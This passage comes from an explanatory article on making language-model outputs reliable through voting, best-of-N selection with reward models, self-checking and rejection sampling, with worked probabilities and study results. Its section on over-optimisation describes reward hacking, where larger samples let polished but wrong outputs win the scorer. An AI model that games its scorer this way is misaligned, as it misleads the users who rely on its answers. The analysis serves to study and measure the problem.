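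Longer reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long written chain of reasoning, so he could compare the two modes with identical weights. He measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this probability is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

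where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. With six wrong samples, four saying 40 and two saying 45, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%.

Turning on reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore weakens the assumption behind voting, but the assumption matters for fewer problems.

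Tan and colleagues offer some hope for polling different models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the shared errors in the polling study, because two models can share errors much more often than chance would predict and still make most of their errors separately.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found shared errors in much newer models. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and similar sources, along with several variants of each question. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if their failures were unrelated. Part of the excess may come from hard questions, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error.

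### What agreement measures

Agreement among samples shows that an answer is stable, meaning that the model would probably give it again. Whether stability is evidence of truth depends on how often wrong answers are stable too. Similarly, passed tests are convincing only if a faulty program would probably have failed them.

Zhang and colleagues' consistency score compares a model's answer to a question with its answers to three variants. Most variants changed the input, such as by rewording the question or reordering the options, so this test differs from resampling one prompt. About 92.5% of the right answers had a high score (0.8 or more), but so did 60% of the wrong ones. A high score therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 92.5/60, or about 1.5.

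The error rate was 8.7% overall, 5.8% among high-scoring answers and 34% among the rest. A developer who sent only the low-scoring answers to a human reviewer would catch 40% of the errors by reviewing about a tenth of the answers. In most of the errors that this would miss, the model had given the same wrong answer to every variant.

The same factor of 1.5 is much less reassuring when a model is often wrong. If half of its answers were right, a high score would raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only about 61%. If errors scattered so widely that only 5% of wrong answers scored high, the factor would be 18.5 and the probability would rise to 95%.

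An audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), found a case where agreement among samples barely predicted correctness. It used 50 samples per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

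The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the test on 48 of the questions, using fixed versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, although the two models were equally accurate. Both models date from 2025, and the audit is too narrow to give a general error rate for unanimous answers.

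A developer cannot assume that agreement is as informative for their own model and task as it was for someone else's. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small set of real inputs and counting how many of the errors have high agreement. This requires correct answers, which voting seemed to avoid, but only for that set.

Agreement also cannot establish what the developer meant. If all 100 samples reject a phone number because it has a country code, the vote shows that the model applies one meaning of "valid" consistently, but the developer may have intended another.

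## When can voting drive errors close to zero?

Even a large vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, but when the right answer is much more common than any other, a few extra votes can make an error extremely unlikely. The strongest case for voting is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built on this fact in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It made more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

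The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

Language models do badly when they write out a long solution in one reply. In earlier work that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a similar drop even when the prompt included an explicit algorithm. Early mistakes may be one cause, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors.

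### How MAKER works

MAKER has three parts:

1. **One move per call.** Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the software puts into the next prompt.
2. **Voting.** For each move, the software samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the position match exactly.
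3. **Discarding suspicious replies.** The software throws away any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws another. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.

The model has nothing to plan because the strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

Short calls make voting practical. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will get 1,000 moves in a row right about once in 23,000 tries, so two long replies would almost never match. Voting on each move also removes a mistake before later moves can build on it. Computer memory and communication networks also use redundancy to correct small errors as they occur. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) draws this parallel with coding theory, though it notes that the similarity is in structure,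 not mechanism.

### The chance of a flawless run

Let p be the probability that a single reply is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies give the same answer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) supports this assumption by proving that merging several wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win an ordinary vote.

Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

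P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If every step has the same p and errors are independent, the probability that all s steps are right is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the results for 1,048,575 steps and p = 0.99.

| Lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | almost 0% |
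| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so the task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A lead of five would be enough for about 100 million steps. The required lead, k, therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so it also grows slowly. Raising k from 3 to 4 raises it from 3.1 to 4.1.

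These figures depend heavily on p. With p = 0.6, a 99% chance of a flawless run requires a lead of about 45 votes and about 225 votes per step. In this worst case, as in Condorcet's theorem, extra votes help only if p is above one half.

To choose a model and k, Meyerson and colleagues estimated p on a random sample of steps with known answers. They picked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and aimed for a 95% chance of success. They calculated that a lead of three would be enough, which by the formula requires p of at least 99.64%. MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

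### Correlated errors in the million-step run

The formula assumes that a step the model got wrong once is no more likely than any other to go wrong again. Meyerson and colleagues first tested this by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step was wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because by the 3/n rule up to 0.03% of steps could still go wrong twice, or about 300 in the whole puzzle.

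The full run was a better test. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the software accepted long replies, especially if it also tried to repair badly formatted ones.

Discarding suspicious replies reduced these double errors but did not eliminate them. The error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for shorter replies and rose to about 1 in 10 for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average p and did not change the k the formula required. The benefit came from the few steps that the model tended to get wrong repeatedly.

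In one example of this confusion, at step 539,011, the model wrongly assumed it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and went over the same options until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

The strict format check also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This checks only part of the output, but it works no matter how many replies make the same mistake.

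Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The software lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Some replies read the list backwards, so they treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the new position in two ways, with disk 13 at the start of the list or at the end, and the software counted these as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, the right answer would have competed against a single wrong answer with all of those votes. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

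### Why this puzzle suits voting

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Each step was tiny, and software could compare answers exactly. The right answer also had to be the most likely one at every step, because a single exception can ruin a run.

Suppose one step in the million has p = 0.4. The average p barely changes, but the chance of getting that step right is 23% with a lead of three and 16% with a lead of four. No setting of k would make a flawless run likely, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would have only about a 1% chance of including the bad step.

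The most obvious objection is that a short program can solve the puzzle, and a checker could verify that program. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but reply that they wanted to test whether a system built from language models could carry out a very long series of steps, which required a task on which every error would show.

The reply is fair for an experiment about execution, but the known solution also let them measure p, choose k and confirm that the run contained no errors. A developer who uses a prompt because no program can do the task must either do without this or pay people to label a sample of steps.

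### A puzzle with harder steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red checkers on the left and n blue ones on the right, with a gap between them. The colours must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the strategy, and each call made one move.

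The table shows how often two models completed the puzzle. The last column is for LEAD, a method Pushkin and Abbé designed to fix the failures of voting.

| Model | n | Moves | No voting | Lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
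| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The formula predicts much better results than voting achieved. If all 143 moves at n = 11 were equally hard, a 14% success rate without voting would mean p was about 98.6%. Voting with a lead of three should then succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but it succeeded only 76% of the time. Length alone cannot explain the failures, since GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always completed 288 moves but never completed 255.

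Pushkin and Abbé found that most moves were almost free of errors, while a few went wrong more than half the time. At the hardest steps they examined, the models usually chose a move correctly but dropped or added a checker when copying out a long row of identical ones. More votes could not help, because the same wrong position kept winning the vote.

Since those replies described a board of the wrong length, simple code could have rejected them, much as MAKER's format check rejects a position with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a filter, so their results are better evidence about voting alone than about MAKER as a whole. They suggest that numbering the checkers might also prevent the mistake. Different models mostly struggled with different steps, so mixing models might help too.

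LEAD samples several replies for the next move and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. Otherwise, it asks the model to play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then takes a vote on the current move among the remaining sequences. With o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

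This works only if the first replies disagree. At n = 17, GPT-5.2's replies were so often unanimous and wrong that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes from 17 to 70. Even then, the method failed 20% of the time.

### Tasks without a supplied decomposition

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model break up the task, instead of doing it themselves. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, arithmetic still has exact answers that software can compare.

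Automatic methods do not always find a useful decomposition. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined 14 workflows produced by AFlow, a tool that searches for good ways to combine model calls. Seven simply ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those did worse than ordinary self-consistency.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, applied decomposition and voting to invoices, customer support tickets and contracts. Their employer, Lyzr, sells AI agents. Replies about business documents are rarely identical, so their system uses a text-similarity model to group close answers. For example, "$5M" can count as a vote for "$5,000,000". This removes the need for exact matches but adds a source of error, because two invoice totals that differ by one digit may also be grouped together.

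Patel and colleagues report that up to 13 votes reduced the error rate from 5% per action to 3.4 per million actions. There are good reasons to doubt this. They report the same rate for all three uses, and it is exactly the industrial target the system is named after. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate this low through testing would take about 880,000 actions without an error.

Their own formula for correlated errors also implies a much higher rate. It treats a correlation of ρ as a probability ρ that all the models succeed or fail together, so the error rate after voting is at least ρ × p, where p is the error rate of one model. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. If each model has a 5% error rate, the minimum after voting is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million.

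### What the probability rests on

MAKER's p is an average that researchers measured on a sample of steps, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for each step. In the Miller–Rabin primality test, by contrast, a theorem guarantees the error limit.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how reliable each step must be when later steps cannot repair a mistake. Guaranteeing a success rate of 1 − δ over N steps requires an error rate among accepted results below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For a 95% chance of success over MAKER's million steps, that is about 1 in 20 million. The analysis covers systems that keep the first result to pass a check. More retries make such a system less likely to get stuck but do not make its accepted results more accurate. Improving accuracy takes a better model or a stricter acceptance rule, such as requiring a larger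 lead in a vote.

Even a stricter rule has little effect on shared errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models these errors as an occasional state in which every voter's error rate changes. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a state in which all replies give the same wrong answer, the chance of a flawless run over MAKER's million steps is at most 35%, however large k is.

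Measured correlations between models can be far higher than that. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain after unlimited votes by open models from different families. For models that are right 80% of the time, 21% to 90% of the original error would remain, leaving an error rate of 4% to 18%. MAKER's samples all came from one model on much easier questions, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But because errors can be this correlated, a developer cannot assume that a low error rate on another task will keep falling as votes are added.

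MAKER's success is also only one run, which by itself shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of another success is at least 5%. The voting pattern is better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the formula predicts when errors are mostly independent.

A contested vote at least gives a warning. Software could have flagged step 10,241 after a few rounds and sent it to a person. But if the first three replies had all made the same wrong move, MAKER would have accepted it immediately.

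## When does the highest-scoring sample deserve trust?

Voting works only when software can tell whether two answers match, and it rarely returns a correct answer that the model seldom gives. Best-of-N has neither limitation because it scores each sample separately. It can choose among a hundred different summaries of a complaint, or return a correct answer that appeared only once, but the result depends on how good the scorer is.

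### How best-of-N works

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the standard version of best-of-N, which draws its N samples independently and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. Its training data usually consists of pairs of outputs, with a label showing which one a person preferred. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer output y to output y′ with probability

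1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

where r is the score. A lead of two points means that people would prefer the higher-scoring output 88% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so a score on its own does not show whether an output is any good.

A process reward model scores each step of the written reasoning. In the problem about Henry's bike trip, it could give a low score to the step that subtracts only the first 20 miles. Software then combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest.

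Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge outputs, either by grading each one or by picking one from a list. Such a judge is itself a prompt program, so no mechanical check can establish that it judges correctly.

### Ranking when every candidate is wrong

Because best-of-N only ranks its samples, it returns one even when all of them are wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this by letting the people who compare outputs for the training data reject all of them. The reward model learns a rejection threshold for each prompt and shifts its scores so that the threshold is zero. If every candidate scores below zero, the software can return nothing or draw more samples. The threshold is only an estimate, so a wrong output can still score above it.

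Reward models can also choose badly when a right answer is available. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports a test of 14 scorers, one of which judged answers only by length, on about 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Each question came with 32 sampled answers, including at least one right and one wrong. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than always picking the same sample number, such as the seventeenth answer to every question.

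The sample numbers are arbitrary, but the researchers picked the best-performing number in hindsight, so luck alone would probably put it a few percentage points above a random choice. A scorer that reads the answers should still beat it comfortably.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs for some input are right and 39% are obviously wrong. The remaining 1% are also wrong but score highest, perhaps because they contain a polished argument with a hidden gap. The scorer ranks every right output above every obviously wrong one.

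Best-of-N returns a misleading output whenever the samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns a right output when no sample is misleading and at least one is right, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.39^N.

| N | At least one sample is right | Returns a misleading output | Returns a right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 94% |
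| 20 | almost 100% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99% | 1% |

Drawing a few samples helps a great deal, but beyond about five, each extra sample makes the result worse. The average score of the returned output keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would miss this over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking.

The scorer in this example would look excellent in an ordinary test. Given one right and one wrong output at random, it ranks the right one higher 97.5% of the time, because only one wrong output in 40 is misleading. Best-of-N still fails because a large sample is likely to contain a misleading output, which always gets the highest score. A majority vote over a large sample would return the right answer here, since 60% of the samples give it, but voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one.

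Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy on GSM8K rise with N and then fall, even as scores from a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters kept rising. With that reward model, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With a reward model five times as large, it was 13.1% more accurate, so the safe number of samples depends heavily on the scorer.

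*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using a method that steers each token by reward instead of choosing among finished samples. Stronger steering raised the average reward, but the share of outputs that GPT-4 judged to win or tie a comparison fell below 40%. A tight enough cap on the reward for each token prevented the drop.

### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

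Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is a poor method or a good one that developers can overuse. Huang and colleagues assume that each output has a true quality, which the scorer estimates imperfectly. They measure the scorer's error, ε, by squaring the difference between score and quality, averaging over the model's ordinary outputs and taking the square root. They then compare the average quality of what best-of-N returns with that of a better target model. The shortfall is called regret. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that once N is large enough,

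regret ≤ C/N + ε√N.

C is large when the model rarely produces the outputs the target would give. The first term shrinks as N grows because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can make any output up to N times as likely as in a single draw, including the outputs the scorer most overrates.

The best N balances the two terms, which makes the regret roughly ε^(2/3) for a fixed C. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there are cases where best-of-N does no better than this, whereas an ideal method would reduce regret to roughly ε. If ε = 0.001, the regret is about 0.01 for best-of-N in those cases and about 0.001 for the ideal method.

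#### The pessimistic alternative

Their own method achieves the lower figure by distrusting very high scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Calculate a cutoff from the scores and a setting that controls how cautious the method is.
3. Go through the samples and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Return the first one accepted.

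In the example above, suppose obviously wrong outputs score 0, right ones 0.8 and misleading ones 1, and the cutoff is 0.5. Right outputs exceed the cutoff by 0.3 and misleading ones by 0.5, but right outputs are 60 times as common as misleading ones. The method therefore returns right and misleading outputs in the ratio 60 × 0.3 to 1 × 0.5, or 36 to 1. It is right about 97% of the time, compared with 1% for best-of-500, and a larger N does not change the method's accuracy.

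#### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block worked on both papers. Their theorems do not contradict each other because the papers define success differently.

Sriraman and Block argue that for open-ended tasks, people usually compare outputs in pairs and nobody observes a numerical quality. They therefore measure success by win-rate, the probability that the returned output is better than a fresh sample from the model, counting a tie as half a win. They also measure the scorer's error on pairs, by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary outputs is better.

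| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | high average quality | high win-rate |
| Scorer's error | squared difference from true quality | wrong rankings of pairs |
| Best-of-N with the best N | can fall well short of the ideal | optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | over-optimises | over-optimises |

The choice of goal matters most when a few outputs are far better or worse than the rest. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a quality of 100 and the others are all between 0 and 1. Returning the best ordinary output instead of the exceptional one loses at least 99 points of quality, but it lowers the win-rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the best ordinary output already beats almost every other output. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare outputs of this kind.

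The disagreement disappears when outputs are either right or wrong. If the model is right with probability p and the selected output is right with probability q, the win-rate is 1/2 + (q − p)/2, so raising the selected output's accuracy also raises its win-rate. Both papers conclude that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for such tasks. The disagreement therefore matters little for the phone-number prompt but could matter for "Summarise this complaint fairly".

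A win rate can hide serious harm. If one summary of a complaint omits a minor date and another accuses the wrong person of fraud, each counts as one loss. Average quality would separate them only if someone could put a number on the difference, and preference data usually records which output people preferred but not by how much.

Huang and colleagues' experiments are inconclusive. All their main tasks had right or wrong answers, and on such tasks their theory predicts little difference between their method and best-of-N. They also chose the best caution setting for their own method but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Their method avoided the loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model, but with the two largest reward models it did about as well as best-of-N on GSM8K.

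#### A simpler safeguard

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to prevent over-optimisation by returning a random output from the top-scoring fraction instead of the single best. In the example, the top fifth of a large sample contains 19 right outputs for every misleading one, so this method is right 95% of the time however large N becomes. But the developer has to choose the fraction, and if they chose the top 1%, every output in it would be misleading.

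*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) estimates the preference between each pair of samples instead of giving each sample a score. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. The method then chooses among the samples with probabilities that perform as well as possible against any rival choice. Its guarantee still weakens as the errors in the estimated preferences grow.

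A developer cannot choose N from these theorems alone, because the formulas depend on the scorer's error and on how often the model produces good outputs. Huang and colleagues note that the safe N may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt. A developer with labelled inputs can at least measure accuracy at several values of N and use the one with the highest accuracy.

### Models that check their own samples

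A developer without a reward model can ask the model that wrote the samples to check them. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested this in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. For each question, the model wrote 200 solutions and checked the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the solution right or wrong. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed. If the leading solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared each pair of them 100 times.

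The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single sample | Majority of 200 | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Scoring can find a correct answer that voting would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. That solution scored 98%, while the best wrong answer scored 76% and the most common answer scored 36%. In the over-optimisation example, the top-scoring output was also rare but was wrong, and the method provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

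More samples also made the checking more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found this on questions with at least one right solution, even though extra samples can add more wrong solutions to reject. Their explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to include a right solution that is clearly written and therefore easier to check. The result holds for up to 200 samples but does not rule out a decline beyond that.

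Much of the gain came from comparing solutions in pairs. Without these comparisons, self-checking got 457 of the MATH problems right, slightly fewer than the majority vote. Models often miss an error when they read one solution by itself, but differences between two solutions show them where to look.

Self-checking still missed many right answers. On LiveBench's spatial reasoning questions, at least one of the 200 solutions was right 96% of the time, but self-checking returned a right one only 47% of the time. AIME had only 15 questions, and Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the expense. They estimate that checking all 200 solutions to one AIME question 50 times would cost about $650.

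A single simple check was far less reliable. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their experiments and asked other models whether each solution was right. GPT-4o identified only 31% of the wrong solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 69%. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones probably check better.

### The same check with a different checker

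A model that misreads a question when solving it may misread it again when checking the answer. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* by changing only the checker.

Each of three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, attempted every mathematics problem four times. When a model's four answers to a problem disagreed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, test whether the solution used them correctly, and call it sound or flawed. A fixed rule then either chose a solution the checker had called sound or kept the majority answer. In one condition the solver checked its own solutions, and in the other gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, checked them. Both conditions used the same prompt, solutions and rule.

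| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Majority of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Independent checker | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| **Wrong solutions approved** | | | |
| Solver checks itself | 36.5% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Independent checker | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| **Right solutions approved** | | | |
| Solver checks itself | 57.0% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
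| Independent checker | 86.7% | 60.8% | 25.0% |

On GSM8K, the solvers approved their own wrong solutions about 20 times as often as the independent checker approved them. In one problem, Sara earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The solver quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how strong a checker's evidence must be to overturn a vote. In their GSM8K development data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time. A checker's approval justifies choosing the single-vote answer only if it is about 32 times as likely for a right solution as for a wrong one. The solvers' approval was only 1.6 times as likely (57.0/36.5), too low to overturn a three-to-one vote. The independent checker's ratio was 47.5, which is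 above the threshold.

The experiment does not show that independence caused the improvement. The independent checker had 117 billion parameters, came from a different model family than the solvers, and had been trained to reason. Any of these differences could explain its better judgement. It had also helped select half of the problems by solving them correctly, which could have inflated its score on that half, but it still beat the vote on the other half.

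The elaborate checking procedure did not explain the gain either. Accuracy was higher on all three benchmarks when gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely and picked a solution, reaching 36.7% on JEEBench. Neither kind of check ran when all four answers agreed, although 46% of the unanimous answers on JEEBench were wrong.

Training can make a model a better checker without making it larger. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-8B, which gave high scores to almost everything. They showed it pairs of solutions to problems with known answers and rewarded it for accurate scores. It became better at recognising when both solutions were wrong, so a developer could use it to decide when to draw more samples. The training needed problems whose answers software could check reliably, so they removed proofs and ambiguous questions from the data.

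### Does a strong judge select or solve?

When a strong judge picks the right answer from a list, it may have recognised a good solution, or it may have solved the problem itself and looked for a match. In the second case, the developer could skip the samples and have the judge's model answer the problem directly.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured the difference with multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a judge then watched the video and picked an answer. The judge also answered the same questions without seeing the eight attempts. The Selection Increment is the difference between the judge's accuracy with the attempts and without them.

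| Benchmark | Judge | Judge alone | Majority of 8 | Judge with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.3% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| MLVU-Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 72.9% | 70.9% |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 87.8% |

When Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, selected from eight attempts on TempCompass, it beat the vote by eight percentage points. That lead doesn't show that it was good at selecting, because it did slightly better when it answered alone. The eight attempts used more compute without improving the answers.

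GPT-5.6 Sol did seem to select on Video-Holmes, where it was more accurate with the candidates than without them, and more accurate than the vote. But that result is fragile, because judges sometimes gave an answer that none of the eight attempts had proposed, and the usual scoring counts this as a successful selection if the answer is right. When the researchers stopped counting such answers and corrected for multiple comparisons, the judges' strongest advantage over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

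A judge can have a large Selection Increment and still not be worth using. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, gained 19.3 percentage points from seeing the candidates, mainly because it answered so poorly alone. A majority vote, which needs no judge, still scored seven points higher.

Phi-3.5-Vision also favoured options near the start of the list. On another benchmark, EgoSchema, it chose option A up to eight percentage points more often than A was correct, while the more capable judges stayed within 1.4 points. Shuffling the options and asking again would help a developer detect this bias.

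Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how often gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems without seeing any solutions, so their gain may also come partly from the model solving the problems itself. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends comparing the vote, the judge alone and the judge shown the candidates on a small labelled set. If the judge has already chosen among the samples, the comparison needs only one more answer from it per question, given without the candidates.

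## What happens when an imperfect test decides which sample to keep?

Best-of-N compares samples with each other and always returns one. Rejection sampling instead tests each sample separately, returning it if it passes and drawing another if it fails. It uses the propose-and-reject loop, but with an imperfect verifier in place of a sound checker.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 20% of a model's samples for some input are right. All of the right samples pass the test, but so do 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 samples, 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass on average, so a sample that passes is right with probability 20/28, or about 71%.

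More generally, let s be the probability that a sample is right, T the share of right samples that pass, and F the share of wrong samples that pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(right | passes) = sT / (sT + (1 − s)F).

A sample that passes has the same 20-to-8 odds of being right whether it is the first or the hundredth, because the formula does not include the number of draws. Extra draws only reduce the chance that the loop ends with nothing to return. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right sample within N draws is the ceiling, here 71%, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N samples passes.

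| Maximum draws | At least one sample is right | Returns a right sample | Returns a wrong sample | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |

A better test raises the ceiling. For 99% of the passing samples to be right in this example, the test could pass at most 0.25% of the wrong ones. By the 3/n rule, a developer would have to run the test on about 1,200 wrong samples, with none passing, to show that it is that strict.

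The ceiling also depends on how hard the input is. If only 2% of the samples were right, the original test would select a right answer 17% of the time. A test that is adequate for easy inputs can therefore be much too weak for hard ones.

Rejecting right samples only makes the search take longer when the checker is sound, but with an imperfect test it also lowers the highest accuracy that more sampling can reach. If the test in the example rejected half of the right samples, only 10 right ones would pass for every 8 wrong ones, and accuracy would fall from 71% to 56%.

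### Can many attempts replace a stronger model?

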